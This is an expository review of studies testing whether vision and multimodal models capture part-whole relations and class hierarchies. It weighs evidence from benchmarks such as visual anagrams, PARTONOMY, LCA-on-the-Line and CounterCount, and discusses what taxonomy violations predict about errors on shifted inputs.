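A whole depends on both its parts and their arrangement. In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested whether networks are sensitive to this arrangement by cutting silhouettes of objects in half, flipping the bottom half and rejoining the halves. They concluded that deep networks miss the configuration of a shape, and *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) repeats this conclusion for vision transformers. However, the flip does not change a symmetrical shape, and silhouettes omit much of the information in a network's usual input.

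Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, devised a stricter test. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A model passes only if it recognises both objects. With nine possible classes, random guessing succeeds about 1.2% of the time (1/81).

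Scores varied widely across 86 models. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels passed 23.6% of the pairs, while a SigLIP model of the same size passed 77.8%, although the two are about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The reported scores are consistent with a test of only 72 pairs, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between these two is far too large to be chance. The best models came close to human performance, so Baker and Elder's conclusion doesn't hold for vision transformers in general.

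BagNets are a useful comparison because they use only small areas of a picture and can't relate distant ones. One BagNet classifies 61% of ImageNet pictures correctly but passed just 5.5% of the anagram pairs. A model can therefore reach 61% accuracy on normal photographs with almost no sensitivity to how parts are arranged.

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention between patches in DINOv2's middle layers. The score collapsed when each patch could attend only to neighbours within one or two patches, but hardly changed when it could attend only to more distant patches. This is good evidence that the model uses relations between distant regions.

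However, the pieces are squares, and a square that shows an ear in one picture may show part of a leg in the other. The researchers point out that the test concerns whole shapes and doesn't directly probe how objects are composed of parts. A model could pass it and still fail to detect that an owl has three wings.

### Naming parts and outlining them

In *PARTONOMY*, Blume, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested multimodal language models that can also draw outlines. Their main test set has 1,068 pictures with 534 object labels and 862 part labels, many of them specialised, such as the spraying rig of an agricultural plane. Some questions ask which parts of an object are visible, or which of those parts another kind of object has or lacks. Others ask for the parts and then the object (part-to-whole), or for the object and then the parts (whole-to-part). The model chooses among five answers and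 outlines the parts it has named.

The wrong answers are hard to spot because the researchers made them by adding, removing or replacing parts in the correct list, choosing parts that often occur with the others. If the right answer is "wings, propeller, spraying rig", a wrong one might replace the spraying rig with a row of windows, so a model can't find the right list just by rejecting unlikely combinations.

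The table shows accuracy for naming visible parts, where guessing gets 20%, and the average IoU of the outlines. The "after" columns give results after fine-tuning on other part datasets that the researchers had converted to the same format.

| Model | Naming, before | Outlines, before | Naming, after | Outlines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-13B | 21.9% | 5.9% | 30.7% | 33.6% |
| PixelLM-13B | 35.0% | 6.8% | 16.5% | 36.8% |
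| GLaMM | 48.6% | 5.3% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| PLUM (the researchers' own) | 60.2% | 14.5% | 42.1% | 36.2% |

The paper's headline figure, LISA's 5.9%, is weak evidence about whether models can identify an object's parts. GLaMM drew the worst outlines before fine-tuning but was the second most accurate at naming parts. Fine-tuning improved every model's outlines but made three of the four worse at naming. Some models often drew no outline, which scores zero whether or not they can identify the parts. Two segmentation models that were given the correct list of parts, and only had to outline them, still scored 11.5% and 13.5%.

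Some of the naming errors may reflect a bias toward answers of a certain length, since LISA tended to choose lists that were too short and GLaMM lists that were too long. LISA had also lost most of its ability to answer ordinary questions about pictures when its developers trained it to draw outlines, so its near-chance score does not indicate how well multimodal models perform in general, especially those of late 2026.

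The order of the questions had a more consistent effect. All four original models identified the object more often after choosing its parts (PLUM rose from 59% to 72%) and chose the right parts more often after naming the object (PLUM rose from 59% to 71%). The models evidently connect parts with wholes, but the connection may come from text. A model that has just written "spraying rig" could guess "agricultural plane" without using the picture. Asking the same questions without the pictures would show how much of the gain depends on them.

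### Rules about parts

People can also write down rules about parts and check a network against them. Gesina Schwalbe, Christian Wirth and Ute Schmid did this in 2022 with rules such as "a visible head implies a person". A concept detector, which is a probe trained on the network's activations, reports whether there is a head, and the network's own output reports whether there is a person. Both give degrees of confidence, so the check uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common version, the truth of "head implies person" is

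min(1, 1 − head + person).

If the detector is 90% confident of a head and the network is only 20% confident of a person, the rule has a truth value of 0.3, which suggests that the network has missed the person.

The rule that a network detecting a head must also detect a person follows from Smith and colleagues' "all-some" definition, since every human head is part of some human. But the rule is weaker than the part-of relation. A network that detects a head in one corner and a different person in the other satisfies it, unless a further rule requires the head to lie inside the person's outline. A network that never detects a head also satisfies it. When the rule fails, the detector may be wrong, or the head may belong to a statue.

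*HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) uses parts to explain why a network chose a class. It looks up the visible parts of the class in a knowledge base. If the class is missing, it uses a broader class from WordNet, so a seagull gets the parts of a bird. It then gathers pictures of each part and trains a part classifier on the original network's features. To explain a prediction, it locates each part in the input picture, covers it up and measures how far the network's confidence in the class drops.

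Covering a single part roughly halved the network's confidence on average, so the network depends on those regions, but this doesn't show that it represents them as parts of a whole. A BagNet would probably also lose confidence if someone covered a cat's head, although it is barely sensitive to how the pieces of an object fit together.

Transformers pose a further difficulty because each patch's vector also takes in information from the rest of the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) demonstrates this with a bird species classifier that scores each part separately. The researchers replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a picture of the species that the classifier ranked second. In an ordinary transformer, the new part's score still favoured the original species in 86% of 1,040 swaps. When the researchers prevented the parts from exchanging information, this happened in only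 3%. A detector trained on a transformer's "wing" patches may therefore be responding largely to the rest of the bird.

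## What violations say about failures on new inputs

A wing detector that responds to the rest of the bird works on ordinary photographs, where wings appear with their usual birds, but fails when someone swaps the wing. A model that violates the relations between classes or parts could likewise make few errors on familiar inputs and many on new ones. Some studies test whether models with more violations also make more errors on new inputs. Others change the model or the input and check whether the errors change too, which gives stronger evidence. In some cases, nobody has measured the relation, and the errors only resemble those that a broken relation would cause.

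### Why a broken relation might predict an error

A classifier that recognises ostriches by the grass around them will do well on photographs from grasslands and badly on a drawing of an ostrich on white paper. Its mistakes on ordinary photographs could reveal this weakness before it sees such a drawing. It will sometimes mistake an ostrich for a lion, because lions also stand on grass, while a classifier that relies on long legs is more likely to mistake an ostrich for a crane.

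Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, make this argument and illustrate it with four simulated classes. Classes 1 and 2 are siblings, and so are classes 3 and 4. Two features tell the classes apart, with these average values:

| Class | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 17 | 21 |

Feature A has similar values for sibling classes, and feature B doesn't. On familiar data, a classifier trained on feature B was wrong 14% of the time, and one trained on feature A was wrong 33% of the time. When the researchers removed feature B from the data, the feature B classifier's error rose to 75%, the rate for guessing among four classes, while the feature A classifier's was 32%. The mistakes on familiar data were a warning of this, since all of the feature B classifier's mistakes were between sibling pairs, while nearly all of the feature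 A classifier's were within a pair.

However, the result depends on which feature the researchers removed. If they had removed feature A instead, the classifier that respects the taxonomy would have dropped to chance accuracy. The argument therefore works only if sibling classes share the features that survive the change. That is plausible for drawings, which keep an ostrich's neck and legs but often leave out the grass.

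To help predict failures on new inputs, a violation must also come from the model itself rather than from the test. If a "bird" feature misses owls because of absorption in a sparse autoencoder, the miss is no reason to expect the model to make errors about owls. Similarly, an HCA gap caused by unfamiliar Latin names is no evidence of how the model will handle drawings.

### Mistake distance and shifted pictures

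Shi and colleagues' measure is a version of mistake severity. Let n(v) be the number of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that fall under v. If y is the right class, y′ the predicted one and a their lowest common ancestor, the distance is

D(y′, y) = I(y) − I(a), where I(v) = log₂(1,000 / n(v)).

Since y is a single class, n(y) = 1 and the distance is log₂ n(a). ImageNet has 59 bird classes, so if "bird" is the most specific class that an owl and a robin share, the distance between them is log₂ 59, or about 5.9. If a wrong answer shares only the root of the tree with the owl, the distance is log₂ 1,000, or about 10. A model's score is the average distance over its wrong answers, so it doesn't directly depend on how many mistakes the model makes.

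ResNet50, trained on ImageNet's labels, classified 73% of ImageNet pictures correctly but only 36% of those in ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. A CLIP model with a similar architecture classified 58% of ImageNet and 56% of ImageNet-R correctly. ImageNet accuracy favors ResNet50, but mistake distance favors CLIP (6.33, against 6.54 for ResNet50), which matches their ranking on renditions. The difference in mistake distance is small. The common ancestor covers a geometric mean of about 93 classes for ResNet50's mistakes and 80 for CLIP's.

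Shi and colleagues made this comparison for 75 models, 36 trained on ImageNet labels and 39 on pictures with text. The table shows how strongly accuracy and mistake distance on ImageNet each correlate with accuracy on five other datasets. Each cell lists the correlation for ImageNet accuracy first and for mistake distance second, ignoring signs.

| Dataset | All 75 models | Trained on labels | Trained with text |
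|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 0.98 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.28 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 0.14 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet50) | 0.09 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.83 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 0.52 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

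Mistake distance predicts better than plain accuracy over all 75 models, mainly because it separates the two groups. Within either group, accuracy predicts about as well as distance, except on ImageNet-A, where distance has a modest advantage among the models trained with text. The first column is therefore weaker support for the taxonomy than it looks. Models trained on web pictures with text have seen far more drawings and odd photographs, which could explain both their milder mistakes and their better scores. Recording which group each model belongs to might improve the predictions as much as measuring distance does. The 75 models are also less varied than they might seem, since 30 are versions of OpenCLIP and some are copies of the same model saved one pass through the data apart.

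The result also holds without WordNet, though more weakly. The researchers replaced WordNet with groupings made by clustering a model's image features, and repeated this for all 75 models. The correlation with accuracy on renditions fell from 0.88 to an average of 0.71, and on ObjectNet from 0.96 to 0.93. They clustered the classes separately at each level, so a small group didn't have to fit inside a larger one. A rough measure of which classes are similar is therefore enough to produce much of the effect.

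In the first of the study's two interventions, the researchers retrained the last layer of six image classifiers with an extra term that gave partial credit to classes near the right one in WordNet. ResNet50's accuracy on renditions rose from 36.5% to 42.5%, with almost no change on ImageNet. The other five gained only 1 to 2 points. Groupings from clustering also helped, though less than WordNet. A run with a shuffled tree would show how much of the gain comes from the taxonomy and how much from softer labels in general.

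The second intervention did have such a control. The researchers added each class's ancestors to the description that CLIP compares with a picture, as in "dalmatian, which is a type of dog". Accuracy on renditions rose from 66.7% to 68.5% with the correct ancestors and fell to 55.7% with randomly chosen ones. The correct ancestors also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 3.7 points, about as much as on the shifted datasets, so they improved recognition in general rather than generalisation specifically. Some of the gain may come from clearing up ambiguous names such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

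### Training towards human similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, changed the whole image encoder instead of its last layer. They started from an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that fits least. A model can make the same choice from the similarities s between its vectors. The probability that pictures i and j belong together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

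exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)].

The human judgements covered only 1,854 objects. To get more data, the researchers fitted a linear map to the vectors of a large SigLIP model so that its choices resembled people's. They then ran this "teacher" on ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures and trained other models to match its probabilities.

The training made the models' groupings much more like people's. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, a standard ImageNet classifier agreed with the majority of people 36% of the time before training, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. After training it agreed 68% of the time, more often than one person agrees with the majority of the others (62%). Training also moved its vectors for lizards towards those for other animals. They had been close to the vectors for some plants and fruits with similar colours,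 textures or backgrounds.

Generalisation also improved, with every model doing better on all four BREEDS tests. In these tests, a classifier learns a broad class from some of its subclasses and then has to recognise others. For example, it might learn "dog" from dalmatians and schnauzers and then be tested on poodles. When classifiers had one labelled example per class, 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset improved, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 points.

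This intervenes on the models' vectors, so it is better evidence than a correlation, but the training changed more than the hierarchy because the models also learned from a large, capable SigLIP model. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not learned from human judgements, and most of the improvement with one labelled example remained. The human judgements added a small further gain, improving results in 80 of 110 combinations.

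The evidence that the human judgements mattered for BREEDS is indirect. Some of the models did better on one of the four tests than the teacher whose judgements they had learned from. The test classes were also not entirely new. The BREEDS classes and the sets of three pictures both came from ImageNet, so the encoders had already trained on pictures of poodles, for example, although the classifier on top of them had not. Pulling the members of each broad class together should help on a test like this almost by design.

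The benefits also shrank as the starting model got better. Two SigLIP models became slightly worse on corrupted pictures and renditions. For the newer SigLIP 2, the effect on ImageNet variants was negligible or harmful. A more human-like hierarchy can improve generalisation, but these results don't show that it always does.

### Passing a new property from birds to robins

Researchers can test whether a language model makes subclass inferences by introducing an invented animal as a bird and checking whether the model gives it a bird's properties. Kanishka Misra and colleagues built COMPS in 2023 to test this kind of inference. Such behavioural tests don't show whether a model extends a property from birds to robins because robins are birds or because the two words have similar representations.

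Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, distinguished between the two explanations by making up the property instead of the animal. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The model can't have learned the answer from text, because "daxable" isn't a real word. The test has 2,016 pairs in which the second class is a subclass of the first, and 2,016 in which it isn't. In half of the pairs that aren't subclasses, the second class was chosen to be similar to the first. For instance, bees are more similar to birds than penguins are, by a measure derived from people's odd-one-out choices.

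Four models from 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the second half of the question mentioned a different invented property, they correctly preferred "no" 83% to 98% of the time, so they weren't just answering "yes" to any statement about robins. On average, the models still gave "yes" a higher probability for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones, whether or not the property should pass. But class membership had the larger effect, since the average probability of "yes" for similar pairs outside the class stayed below one half, with one exception for Llama 3 8B.

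The researchers then searched the activations for a component that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A", copied it from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For example, copying it from a prompt about birds and robins to one about birds and orchids should change "no" to "yes". At the best location in each model, 80% to 90% of these swaps gave the predicted answer. A control in which the component had to produce two unrelated words instead of "yes" and "no" did worse, so the effect wasn't just an artifact of the search.

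On pairs where similarity and class membership conflict, such as penguins and bees, success fell to 63–67% with the human-based measure of similarity, but only to 81–85% with a measure based on word senses. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because the same drop would occur if the component carried only class membership and another part of the model added the effect of similarity later.

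The swaps are still good evidence that the models use something close to the subclass relation when they reason about a new property, and that similarity interferes with it. Similarly, the psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. Hesitating over penguins is reasonable if "birds are daxable" is a generalisation with exceptions, like "birds fly", but extending the property to bees is harder to justify.

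### Dogs with five legs

Inheritance can also be too strong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, making three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They asked five leading multimodal models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models had answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, but they were right for 1.0% of the altered birds and 2.5% of the altered mammals. Across this task and six others, including altered flags and logos, about 76% of the answers matched the one the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or a familiar pattern.

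The problem persists in models from 2026, though in a milder form. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one with an unusual number of ears, wheels, tails or other parts. Given four numbers to choose from, people were right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average for 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, and the best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 64.6% of the altered pictures right. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the pictures differ and the models could choose from a list. When the models had to supply the number themselves, their average on altered pictures was slightly lower, at 46.8%.

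Difficulty with counting explains only part of this. On altered pictures, the models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over three wrong options. Models also overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

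Three changes tested whether recognising the animal causes the error:

- Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some pictures might be altered also raised it by 4.3 points.
- Letting four of the models reason before they answered raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models don't need the name to fall back on the usual number. Blurring reduced the errors, which is evidence that recognizing the animal contributes to the bias, but most of the bias survived. Alzahrani and colleagues point out that the parts left sharp often still reveal the animal, since a feathered leg suggests a bird. Removing the background in Vo and colleagues' study had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 21 points. Alzahrani and colleagues also report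 that strengthening a model's attention to the counted parts reduces the bias, which suggests that some of the visual evidence is available inside the model but goes unused.

These errors occur because the models have learned that dogs have four legs and apply that generalisation to a picture that contradicts it. The fault lies in how the models weigh the general rule against the picture, not in the relation they have learned between dogs and legs. A model with no information about dogs would have to count the legs. Better inheritance from "mammal" to "dog" would therefore not fix the error, and could make it worse.

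### Similar objects in two scenes

Co-occurrence might mislead models in a similar way, for example by making them report a keyboard because the picture shows a computer mouse. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as a possible explanation for errors on Common-O Bench. Each of the benchmark's roughly 10,500 questions shows two pictures of everyday objects and asks which objects on a list appear in both. GPT-4o, the best model tested, gave exactly the right set 35% of the time. Across all models, 53% of answers included at least one wrong object, although most models could usually recognise objects in a single picture.

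Ross and colleagues write that models hallucinate more when similar objects are present, and suggest that the models may be relying on co-occurrence in their training data. They took the objects that two pictures have in common, found the two objects with the most similar text embeddings, and correlated that similarity with accuracy. The correlation was negative and significant for 10 of 13 models. It doesn't show that hallucinations in particular increased, because wrong answers also include those that leave an object out.

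The number of shared objects could produce the same correlation. Two shared objects form one pair, while six form 15, so the highest similarity between any two tends to rise with the number of objects. More shared objects also give a model more chances to miss one, and a single miss makes the answer wrong. Comparing only questions with the same number of shared objects would remove this problem. The researchers also didn't measure how often the objects occur together in training data, and two objects can be similar without appearing together. The errors resemble those that co-occurrence would cause, but the study doesn't show that co-occurrence causes them.

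### Where a human hierarchy is a poor guide

Some models generalise well with groupings that differ a lot from people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues' results let us compare two image encoders of the same size, the ImageNet classifier after training towards human similarity and SigLIP without that training.

| Model | Agreement with people on broad categories | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
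| ImageNet classifier, trained towards human similarity | 68% | 40% |
| SigLIP, unchanged | 47% | slightly above 81% |

SigLIP's groupings are much less human-like, yet it is twice as accurate on drawings and other renditions. It learned from a vast collection of web pictures with text, which evidently matters far more here than whether its vectors for animals are close together. So when models have different training data, human-like grouping can be a bad predictor of performance on new inputs, even if it helps when everything else stays the same.

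A model can also group things much as people do and still classify them poorly. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained one model from scratch only on the teacher's odd-one-out judgements. It matched human choices almost as well as the other models did, and on two of the BREEDS tests it performed as well as models with ordinary pretraining. But a classifier given one labelled example of each ImageNet class reached only about 27% accuracy with this model's vectors, compared with 56% with those of a SigLIP model of the same size. The model had learned which things belong together, but not enough detail to tell them apart. Schwalbe and colleagues reported a trade-off between accuracy and human-like trees, but differences between their datasets could explain it, so it may not be another example of this pattern.

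Whether a taxonomy is the right guide also depends on the property being predicted. Rodriguez and colleagues note that whales are likely to share a biological property of bears, because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles may share a way of hunting. A model that predicted that way of hunting for every mammal and no bird would fit the taxonomy and still be wrong. Grouping animals by diet would predict hunting better, but a test based on WordNet would count that grouping as a violation.
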